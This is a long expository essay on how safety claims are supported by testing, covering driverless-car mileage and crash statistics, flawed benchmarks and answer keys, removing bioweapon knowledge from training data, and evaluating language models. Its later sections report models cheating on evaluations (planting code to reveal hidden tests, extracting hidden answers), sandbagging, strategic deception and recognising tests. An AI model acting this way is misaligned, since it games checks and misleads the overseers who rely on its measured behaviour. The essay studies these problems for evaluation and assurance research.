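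This makes good use of scarce labels, since each one covers a whole cell, but a wrong label makes the result wrong throughout its cell. The larger difficulty is that an image made of six million numbers has far more cells than any fleet could record, so the team must estimate the probability of most cells from a few recorded neighbours. Small alterations to a picture of a walking adult also never produce a picture of a child on a scooter. The method is therefore more informative about situations close to those already recorded than about rare ones, where the profile itself is mostly guesswork.

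### Simulators, test tracks and public roads

Trials differ in how much of the real world they contain. Bloomfield and colleagues compare four settings:

| Setting | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated world, simulated hardware | Engineers can stage accidents without risk, monitor everything and repeat a run; potentially cheap, and possible early in development | Images and sensor models may be unrealistic; the model may behave differently in reality; needs a lot of computing power |
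| Simulated world, real hardware | Much of the same control, plus evidence about the actual hardware; users can take part | Input may still be unrealistic; users may behave differently or feel simulator sickness |
| Real vehicle on a test track | Real input, which may include events nobody planned; little risk to the public | Less control; results are hard to repeat and faults hard to trace |
| Real vehicle on public roads | Real input, including unplanned events, in the actual environment | No control of the environment; more risk to other people; results are hard to repeat and faults hard to trace |

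No single test setting provides both repeatable emergencies and real surprises, so a team needs several. The team can stage a child running out from behind a van a thousand times in simulation, a few dozen times on a track with a dummy, and never deliberately on the road. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a hierarchy of simulations of different fidelity, with extra trials where fidelity is lacking. The track runs can also check the simulator. If the detector first reports the dummy at 80 metres in simulation but at 60 metres on the track, the simulated scene is too easy, and the thousand simulated successes are weaker evidence.

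*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator of everyday traffic. In about 6,000 test episodes, the open-source driving software Autoware Universe had 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate used for comparison. But the researchers gave the software the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so the result is evidence about how it plans its route and speed, not about whether a camera would have detected the other cars.

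Simulator results can also justify rejecting a system more easily than accepting it. If a system crashes once every 240 miles, a few thousand simulated miles are enough to show a problem, and engineers can replay each crash to check that the simulator didn't cause it. To accept a system at the human rate in that study, 1.86 crashes per million miles, a team would need about 1.6 million simulated miles without a crash. A computer can simulate that distance, but the simulated world may be too simple to produce some crashes that would happen on real roads, and engineers can't find those missing crashes by replay.

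### The 275-million-mile argument

On public roads, the zero-failure rule gives discouraging figures. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied it to deaths on American roads, which then stood at 1.09 per 100 million miles. To support a claim, with 95% confidence, that a driverless fleet's death rate is no higher, the fleet must drive

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

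without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. In 2016 this was a strong argument that developers could not establish the safety of driverless cars by test driving before they sold them.

That mileage is now achievable. Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the company had reported 170.7 million by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the total came in half a year. But the cars covered those miles while carrying passengers, so the point about evidence before deployment still stands. Waymo calls its road record "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness by the methods in its safety case.

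Under the rule, the 275 million miles must be driven without a death, by one unchanged system, on roads like those the national death rate covers. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways and counts deaths together with serious injuries.

Researchers need fewer miles if they count more common events. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so the zero-failure rule would need only about 800,000 miles. No large fleet avoids every injury, including those that other drivers cause, so researchers compare injury rates instead. A safety case about deaths then needs an additional assumption, because a car that has fewer minor injuries than human drivers might not have fewer deaths.

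### Driverless fleets compared with human drivers

Waymo's own researchers have published the main peer-reviewed comparisons. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of these, published by Kusano and colleagues in 2024 and 2025. The pricing study summarises an analysis of liability insurance claims. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, provided an outside check. In its study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared federal crash reports with police records. The study was still a preprint in July 2026.

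| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human comparison group | Result for the driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Benchmarks from earlier research | 80% lower rate of crashes with any reported injury; 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Human benchmarks, split into 11 types of crash | Largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections |
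| Insurance claims, in the pricing study | 25.3 million | All drivers; separately, drivers of the latest cars with driver assistance | 88% fewer property-damage and 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers; 86% and 90% fewer than the latest cars |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | About 50 million | Drivers in the same four areas and years | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes; 81% fewer injury crashes |
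| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Drivers on surface streets, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |

The five comparisons use different outcomes and different groups of human drivers, and all find fewer crashes. They are not independent, because their mileage overlaps. In the insurance comparison, the advantage is almost as large against new cars with automatic braking, which answers the objection that such a car would do as well.

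A harder problem is that companies must report even slight contact, while people often don't tell the police about a dented bumper. Teoh and colleagues read the federal reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, 22% of the 736 crashes qualified. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, and the human rate was 4.06. A different judgement could change the size of that gap considerably, but it probably wouldn't reverse it. Assuming the 22% also holds for Waymo's crashes alone, the reviewers would have had to accept about 70% of them to make the two rates equal.

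Waymo adjusts in the other direction, raising the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction 74% instead of 82%. The reduction depends more on the city than on this adjustment. Waymo's injury-crash rate varies little by city, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles mostly because of the difference between their human benchmarks.

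Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, and a crash rate 4% above the human rate in Austin, where the sample was small. These results don't contradict Waymo's, because the two sets cover different outcomes and periods. But a safety case that quotes one percentage should explain why that comparison group and kind of crash are the right ones.

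The most serious crashes matter most, and there are few of them. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had about three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo marks a case as unknown if it can't obtain the police report in time, and three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 90%. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data leave out vehicles that weren't touched. For example, it doesn't count a crash in which two other cars collide while avoiding a robotaxi that braked suddenly.

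Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, lists further limits of the IIHS study. The human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so the study doesn't establish that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human crashes. A larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human ones happened in the dark, which the car's sensors should handle well, but this may be because robotaxis do more of their driving then.

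Other companies don't have to publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates in this way. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage but also doesn't show how often crashes happen. According to Waymo's figures, its cars have 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes per mile than human drivers, yet these make up about half of its injury crashes and about a sixth of the human ones. Someone who saw only the mix might wrongly conclude that Waymo's cars are worse at avoiding rear-end collisions.

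Waymo reports 7 pedestrian injury crashes where human drivers would have had 93. This is good evidence about the whole vehicle but weak evidence about any one part. Because Waymo's cars also carry lidar and radar, the camera model could regularly miss people without causing more injury crashes.

### Test scores that did not carry over

In medicine, checking a finished model at a new site is called external validation. These checks, and similar studies of image recognition, show how far a test score can be from performance elsewhere. A lower score at the new site isn't enough to identify what was wrong with the original test, because several faults can cause the same drop.

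Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but the newest models had gained more on the new images than on the old. This counts against what seemed the likely cause of the drop, which was years of choosing models by their score on the old test set. If that were the cause, part of the newest models' progress would have been fitted to the old test, and they would have gained less on the new images.

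How the researchers selected the images mattered much more. Crowd workers had judged whether each candidate image fitted its label. When Recht and colleagues tried to match the original level of agreement among workers, accuracy fell by about 12 points on average. When they kept only the images with the highest agreement, accuracy rose about 2 points above the original. The models and the list of classes were the same in both cases. An ImageNet score therefore describes performance on images of a certain difficulty, and a difference in selection that the dataset's makers would hardly have noticed can change it by more than ten points. Discarding blurred frames because they are tedious to label would be the equivalent mistake for a pedestrian detector.

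*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of a widely used hospital model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the medical-records company that developed the model, had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, it was 0.63. At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

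When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, within the developer's range. This suggests timing explains much of the gap. A model can score well by recognising sepsis that doctors have already started to treat, but that score doesn't support the claim that it warns them in time. Data from more patients at more hospitals would not have fixed this problem. The original test needed a rule about when a correct answer still counts, just as the pedestrian detector is scored only while the car has room to brake.

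### Use outside the tested conditions

A team can allow for some of these problems in advance. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) work through the example of an invented stop-sign recogniser for public streets in Germany. The recogniser may miss at most 2 in 1,000 signs without giving a warning, and they want 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. With 100,000 perfectly labelled images that represent those streets, it passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs.

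But the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the recogniser always fails there. If such use makes up 0.05% of the total, it takes up a quarter of the permitted failures:

0.002 = p × (1 − 0.0005) + 0.0005, so p ≈ 0.0015

where p is the highest miss rate that the test may allow. Safeguards that work while the car drives win some of the allowance back. In the example, the recogniser marks 85 of about 200 failures as doubtful, so with high confidence it catches at least 30% of them. A satellite position check detects nearly all use outside Germany, which accounts for half of the out-of-scope cases.

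| What the argument includes | Highest miss rate allowed in the test | The same, if 0.1% of test labels may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test result alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Failures that the recogniser marks as doubtful | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Position check for use outside Germany | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The last column assumes that every wrong label hides a real failure, which is the worst case for errors that a model shares with its labellers. With the test alone, a label error rate of 0.1% cuts the permitted number of misses from 149 to 64.

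To do this calculation, a team must state how much of the failure allowance each assumption uses. The inputs vary in quality. The 30% comes from a test, while the 0.05% comes partly from the judgement of experts, whom Kläs and colleagues ask to be pessimistic. They also recommend software that detects unfamiliar inputs, but their calculation assumes no benefit from it because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs on which to measure it. Sahu and Carlan suggest using failures after deployment to measure the remaining risk, which is indicated by inputs that pass the monitor and still cause a failure, but this works only for failures that someone notices.

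### What a change does to the evidence

Kläs and colleagues treat the share of out-of-scope use as growing over time, as signs, buildings and road users change. If the 0.05% in their example grew by 0.05 percentage points each year, it would reach 0.2% after three years and use up the whole failure allowance. Without safeguards, no test result could then support the claim, even though the recogniser was unchanged.

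ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), on trials with the British nuclear industry, warns that planned upgrades and unplanned shifts in the data can both invalidate earlier assurance claims. It says that not every change requires complete revalidation, and asks operators to set out in advance how they will judge whether a change affects the inputs, the model's behaviour and the safety functions that depend on it.

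For a driverless fleet, updates are the more immediate problem. Developers change the software many times over hundreds of millions of miles, so the total mileage is evidence about a series of systems. Suppose the latest version has driven five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. By the zero-failure rule, this supports a claim of fewer than 0.6 such crashes per million miles. The human drivers in Waymo's comparison have about 0.34, so the new version's own record can't establish that it is as safe as they are. To use the older miles, the team must argue that the new version is at least as good in every way that affected the old results.

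Recordings can support part of that argument. The team can run the new detector on the old footage, compare its output with the old detector's, and label only the moments where they differ. If the new version finds everyone the old one found, much of the earlier evidence about detection still applies. The same check is far less useful for steering and braking, because the recording can't show how everyone else would have responded to a version that brakes earlier.

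Refusing all updates would preserve the evidence but could leave known faults unfixed. Adelard notes that retraining on data from operation may make failures on unfamiliar inputs less likely, but that it is very hard to estimate how likely such failures are. A team may therefore have to choose between a version with a long record and one that is probably better but has hardly any record.

For early operation, ONR advises operators to start with strict controls, measure how often the system misses things or raises false alarms, and relax a control only when the results show that it is unnecessarily onerous. A team could treat a major update the same way, putting safety drivers back in some of the cars until the new version has a record of its own.

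## Language models: graded answers and behaviour without labels

A pedestrian detector has one task, and people can usually check whether it succeeded. A general-purpose language model writes software, answers medical questions and operates other programs, so nobody can list every situation it will be used in. Its training data contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read. Its answers rarely have a single correct wording, so a program, a person or another model has to grade them. Some safety claims concern dispositions, such as whether the model would deceive its developers, and ordinary observation can't provide labels for those.

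Developers of language models still argue from training data, tests and use, but they often argue that the model *cannot* do something, which reverses the earlier reasoning. A gap in the training images or a failed test is a reason to worry about a pedestrian detector, but if a language model was trained on no virology, or fails a hacking test, its developers offer this as evidence of safety. An error that makes the model look less capable than it is therefore becomes the dangerous kind, although for the detector it did less harm than an error in the other direction.

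### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training text

Developers who argue from training data claim that they removed the dangerous material, so the model never learned it and can't pass it on. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this claim in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text, and compared what the models knew.

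Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for words on a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 specialised documents. Documents containing two or more go to a second, smaller model, which classifies the content as dangerous or as ordinary biology. The strictest version skips the second stage and deletes everything the word list catches, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. In the final phase, the second stage roughly halved the share of documents deleted, from 9.36% to 4.96%. Many of the documents the word list catches are therefore probably harmless, but deleting them is safer here than missing dangerous ones.

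O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons. They found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking, a treatment applied after training to scramble a model's processing of harmful material, lowered scores slightly further. General knowledge did not decline.

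The stronger evidence comes from attempts to teach the models the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models further on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been removed. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on harmless encyclopaedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores. If the knowledge had merely been hidden, a small amount of further training should have brought it out.

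This makes the argument from training data more persuasive than it was for the pedestrian detector, but the persuasive evidence again comes from measuring the finished model. A description of the filter could not have shown how much the model would infer from the remaining text. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents full of false biology, expecting them to suppress the knowledge further. Instead, these documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making the vocabulary familiar enough for the models to guess better.

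The experiment has limits that matter for a safety case:

- A filtered model can use dangerous information that someone hands to it. On 1,000 questions that came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied passages together.
- The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined attacker could go much further. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training material would be the harder thing to obtain, since WMDP's makers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and questions.
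- The models were small, had no training as chatbots, and stopped learning once the unfiltered version reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio. A much more capable model might work out missing facts from chemistry and general biology.
- Filtering seems to work for facts and much less well for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies from 2025, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, who removed toxic and other harmful text. Their models were sometimes *easier* to manipulate afterwards.

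To explain the last result, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a model needs some knowledge of abuse to recognise and refuse it, whereas a laboratory protocol consists of precise details found in few documents. If they are right, a developer could use filtering to support the claim "the model does not know how to culture this pathogen" but not "the model has no tendency to deceive".

An outside assessor would also need to know what a developer removed. By 2025, several companies had mentioned filtering, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had said precisely what they filtered, how much, or how they checked the result.

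### From failed tests to inability

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an inability argument as the claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on what the model is inclined to do or on any safeguard working.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out a safety case for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They begin with a specific danger, for example that the model lets someone with no technical training find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Nobody can test this directly, so they choose proxy tasks, here capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. They set a pass mark by estimating how apprentices and untrained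 people would score. They then test the model, working alone or with a person. If it scores below the mark, they conclude that it can't provide the dangerous help.

They recommend testing the easiest dangerous scenarios first, since a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This reduces the number of tests, but it assumes that the scenarios people find harder are also harder for models.

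Each step also has defeaters. A developer eager to release the model has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly. Separate scores for finding and exploiting weaknesses can miss what happens when the two skills combine. Testers may also fail to draw out everything the model can do, which Goemans and colleagues call underelicitation. Better instructions, a web browser, or further training on worked examples can greatly improve a score. An attacker may later find an improvement the testers missed, or have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark low enough to leave room for such improvements.

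The zero-failure rule applies here with successes counted instead of failures. Suppose the model fails 50 independent tasks, with one attempt at each. With 95% confidence, its chance of success on a task of this kind is below about 6%. But an attacker can try again, and at 6% per attempt, 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the attacker also knows immediately which attempt worked. The test result would be far more reassuring for a task where a failed attempt wastes months, or where a novice can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

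A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for the models of 2024. They proposed checking for it by training the model further on successful solutions, since a model hiding a skill should improve suddenly. The check fails if those solutions don't suit how the model would solve the task. The 2024 judgement is harder to rely on for more recent models, as the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol below illustrates.

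### Answer keys that reject correct answers

An inability argument also depends on the model getting credit for the tasks it solves. Suppose a model counts as harmless if it scores below 50%. If it can solve 60% of the tasks, but one task in five has a faulty test that rejects correct solutions, it scores 48% and is wrongly judged harmless. Adding more tasks or harder ones would not help if their tests had the same fault.

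Faults on this scale are common in well-known benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software bugs from real projects. The model receives the bug report and the code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. Three engineers checked every problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second check of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these problems, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

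In one problem, the hidden tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but the bug report never mentions that name. A programmer who fixes the bug correctly but calls the function something else fails the tests. Tests of this kind affected 35.5% of the 138 problems. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description had left out.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, though the 362 problems that nobody rechecked may include others. If all 82 were impossible, a model without inside knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement may have been broken problems.

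Some models already knew details of the problems or their solutions. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the problem description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to release notes in which that setting appeared. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Solutions in the training data raise scores and strict tests lower them, but a model that remembers the solutions can pass the strict tests, so no fixed correction to the overall score can account for both effects.

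OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer study. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks overall are broken.

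The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 30% are broken, only about 512 are sound, so such a model must have passed at least 75 broken ones. It may have passed some because their tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix, and others through a lucky guess or a remembered solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that the firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' own records of past changes.

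Answer keys can be unreliable even for mathematics problems, which have definite answers. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by professional mathematicians, with funding from OpenAI. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem, and Epoch AI estimated from a second review of a random sample that about one problem in 20 contained an error. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that by June Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. The three figures don't count exactly the same thing, but the first was evidently much too low, even though it came from an expert review of a random sample.

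backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly similar. A wrong key mostly marks correct answers wrong, so this is the expected direction. As with the corrected driving labels, a stable ranking is little help to a safety case.

| Fault | Where it appeared | Effect on the score | Effect on an inability claim |
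|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details missing from the task | OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified; OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | Down | Can hide a dangerous ability |
| The answer key is wrong | Epoch AI, FrontierMath | Down | Can hide a dangerous ability |
| Tests let incomplete solutions through | OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | Up | Can raise a false alarm |
| The model saw solutions in training | OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | Up | Can raise a false alarm |
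| The model copies a fix left in the project's records | The Decoder, SWE-bench Pro | Up | Can raise a false alarm |

A false alarm wastes a developer's time and may delay a release. An undetected ability could lead the developer to release a model with safeguards too weak for what it can do. A team that claims a model can't do something should therefore spend most of its checking effort on the tasks the model failed, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. A team that claims a model is good at something should check the passes first.

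### When another model does the grading

Essays, medical answers and research plans are harder to grade automatically than a hidden string of characters, so developers increasingly have a second model compare each answer with a written standard. This grader also makes errors, and separate estimates are needed of how often it accepts answers that fall short of the standard and how often it rejects answers that meet it.

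Suppose a grading model accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If the tested model is right with probability *p*, the expected score is

0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

A model that is right 20% of the time scores 22%, while one that is right 80% of the time scores 73%. The grader overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than a third of the time and understates it for any model that is right more often. A grader that looked harmless on last year's weaker models can therefore start to understate the ability of this year's.

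To estimate both rates, people have to grade random samples of the accepted and rejected answers before they see the grading model's verdicts. If the grading model comes from the same developer as the tested model or learned from similar text, it may make the same mistakes and accept the tested model's wrong answers, much as labellers and detectors miss the same pedestrians.

OpenAI's study of SWE-bench Pro provides some evidence on how well models work as checkers, though they were judging the benchmark's tasks rather than answers to them. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the types of fault that the agents reported in 74% of cases. The largest difference was in tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents, so the agents may be worst at noticing the fault that inflates scores.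 The comparison can't reveal faults in the 445 tasks that the first automated filter did not flag, and the engineers saw the automated analysis after forming their own view.

Some answers can be graded without an answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. The AI system has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five systems they tested, solved two of the problems (3%). A proof that passes is very unlikely to be wrong if the problem was translated into Lean correctly. Few dangerous abilities can be graded this way, since no program can check that a plan for an attack would work.

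### One set of runs, three time horizons

Even a perfect grader needs a definition of success. METR, which evaluates frontier models, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR gives models software tasks that take skilled people from minutes to a day or so, then estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic setup. Sometimes it planted code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR could treat these attempts in three ways:

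| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None reported; far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

The model and its answers are the same in every row. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that 11.3 hours is roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years.

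Suppose a model attempts eight long tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on four, and fails one honestly. Its success rate is 38% if cheating counts as failure, 88% if it counts as success, and 75% if the cheated attempts are excluded. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first figure and within it under the other two.

Counting a cheat as a failure makes sense if the question is whether people can rely on the model's work, because a program that passes its tests by reading the answers is useless to them. It is a poor choice for supporting a claim that the model lacks an ability, because a cheated attempt doesn't show that the model would have failed without cheating. The estimate of 11.3 hours could therefore be much too low. If the claim is about hacking, extracting hidden source code even demonstrates the ability. Discarding the cheated attempts instead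 left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR could learn more by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again, though a capable model may find others. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the result could depend on the prompt as well as the scoring rule.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR's earlier judgement that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was low-risk had rested partly on a measured time horizon of between 75 and 350 minutes. The newer conclusion may well be correct, but it relies on the developer's scores instead of such a measurement, and it assumes that progress will continue at its usual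 pace. Trends are weakest as evidence about the case that worries people, which is a model that departs from the trend.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

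### Labels for deception

If a model is too capable for an inability argument, its developers may argue that it behaves well even though it could do harm. They then need to know whether it is deceiving them. Researchers have built detectors of deception, often probes, which are small classifiers applied to the model's internal activity. To measure how often a probe is right, they need some examples that are certainly deceptive and some that are certainly honest.

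Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples don't yet exist for strategic deception, the kind that matters most. In strategic deception, a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. A stick insect misleads birds without trying to. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without considering what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A label for strategic deception has to separate cases like the poker player's from the other two, even though the outward behaviour may be the same.

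Researchers can make a label certain by training a model to misbehave, for example by giving wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. They then know which answers are false and why. But the model has probably learned a reflex, and a probe that detects this reflex perfectly might miss a model that reasons about how to mislead its developers. The researchers therefore still don't know whether the trained model is an example of the deception they want to detect.

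More elaborate training doesn't remove the difficulty. One method trains a model on many documents that treat an invented fact as true, so that researchers can tell when the model later denies something it believes. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Slocum and colleagues in which models didn't always come to believe the invented fact, especially if it was implausible. Models trained to lie also tend to confess when asked whether they just lied, which makes them unrealistically easy to catch. Training them not to confess makes it harder to check that they held the belief in the first place.

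The alternative is to put an ordinary model in a situation that encourages lying. In the MASK benchmark, one prompt casts the model as a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a scene like one from a thriller, including a description of its own rigid posture. MASK's procedure would label the reply dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. Smith and colleagues think the model was more likely writing fiction, and writing a character who lies does not deceive the reader.

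In another test, the prompt claimed that a correct answer to a biology question would help the user build a weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. The smaller model Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter but often added a note explaining that it had done so on purpose, so those answers look like deception only if one ignores the note.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to this identity under most questioning. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" is a mistake, not a lie, and a researcher would be wrong to label it a lie because Gemini tells other users that it is Gemini.

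In the terms used earlier for labelling errors, the truth about a model's intentions is usually unobserved and may sometimes be undefined. Smith and colleagues treat a belief as something that helps to predict behaviour across situations, so experimenters can learn more by varying what the model is told about its listener and checking whether the lie changes, as they might with the dog. But a language model's beliefs shift with the prompt and its goals are uncertain, so two very different explanations may fit all the results.

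Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes states a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept these statements as a sound basis for labels in current models. But if researchers count as deceptive only the cases in which the model wrote down its intention, a detector that responds to such statements will appear to catch all deception, and researchers won't learn how well it detects deception that the model didn't write down.

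The simplest remedy would be to look for false statements and ignore motives. False statements are easier to produce and include strategic lies, but they also include honest mistakes, so researchers would still have to establish what the model believed. Detectors trained on simple cases may work very well on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object only that nobody can currently demonstrate this, and a developer is unlikely to halt a profitable release because of a warning from a detector whose accuracy is unknown.

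### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested, whereas a pedestrian detector given the same images behaves the same way on a test track as on the road. Suppose a language model detects 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 1% of the cases it treats as real. The measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in use. If the model detects every test, 30,000 trials without misbehaviour support no claim about its behaviour in use.

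Smith and colleagues measured how convincing some tests are by showing several of Google's models the opening instructions from MASK scenarios and asking whether these were likely to appear in real use. For comparison, they also showed the models instructions that developers had written for their own products. The larger and newer models rated most of the MASK instructions as unconvincing, and every model except Gemma rated most of them as much less plausible than the developers' instructions.

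The question itself may have prompted suspicion, so they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the occupation of the person who wrote each prompt. It very often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones. This is good evidence that the models can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, but weaker evidence that they do so unasked or that their behaviour changes as a result. Gemini's stage directions do, however, suggest that it treated the secret-agent scene as fiction from the start. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

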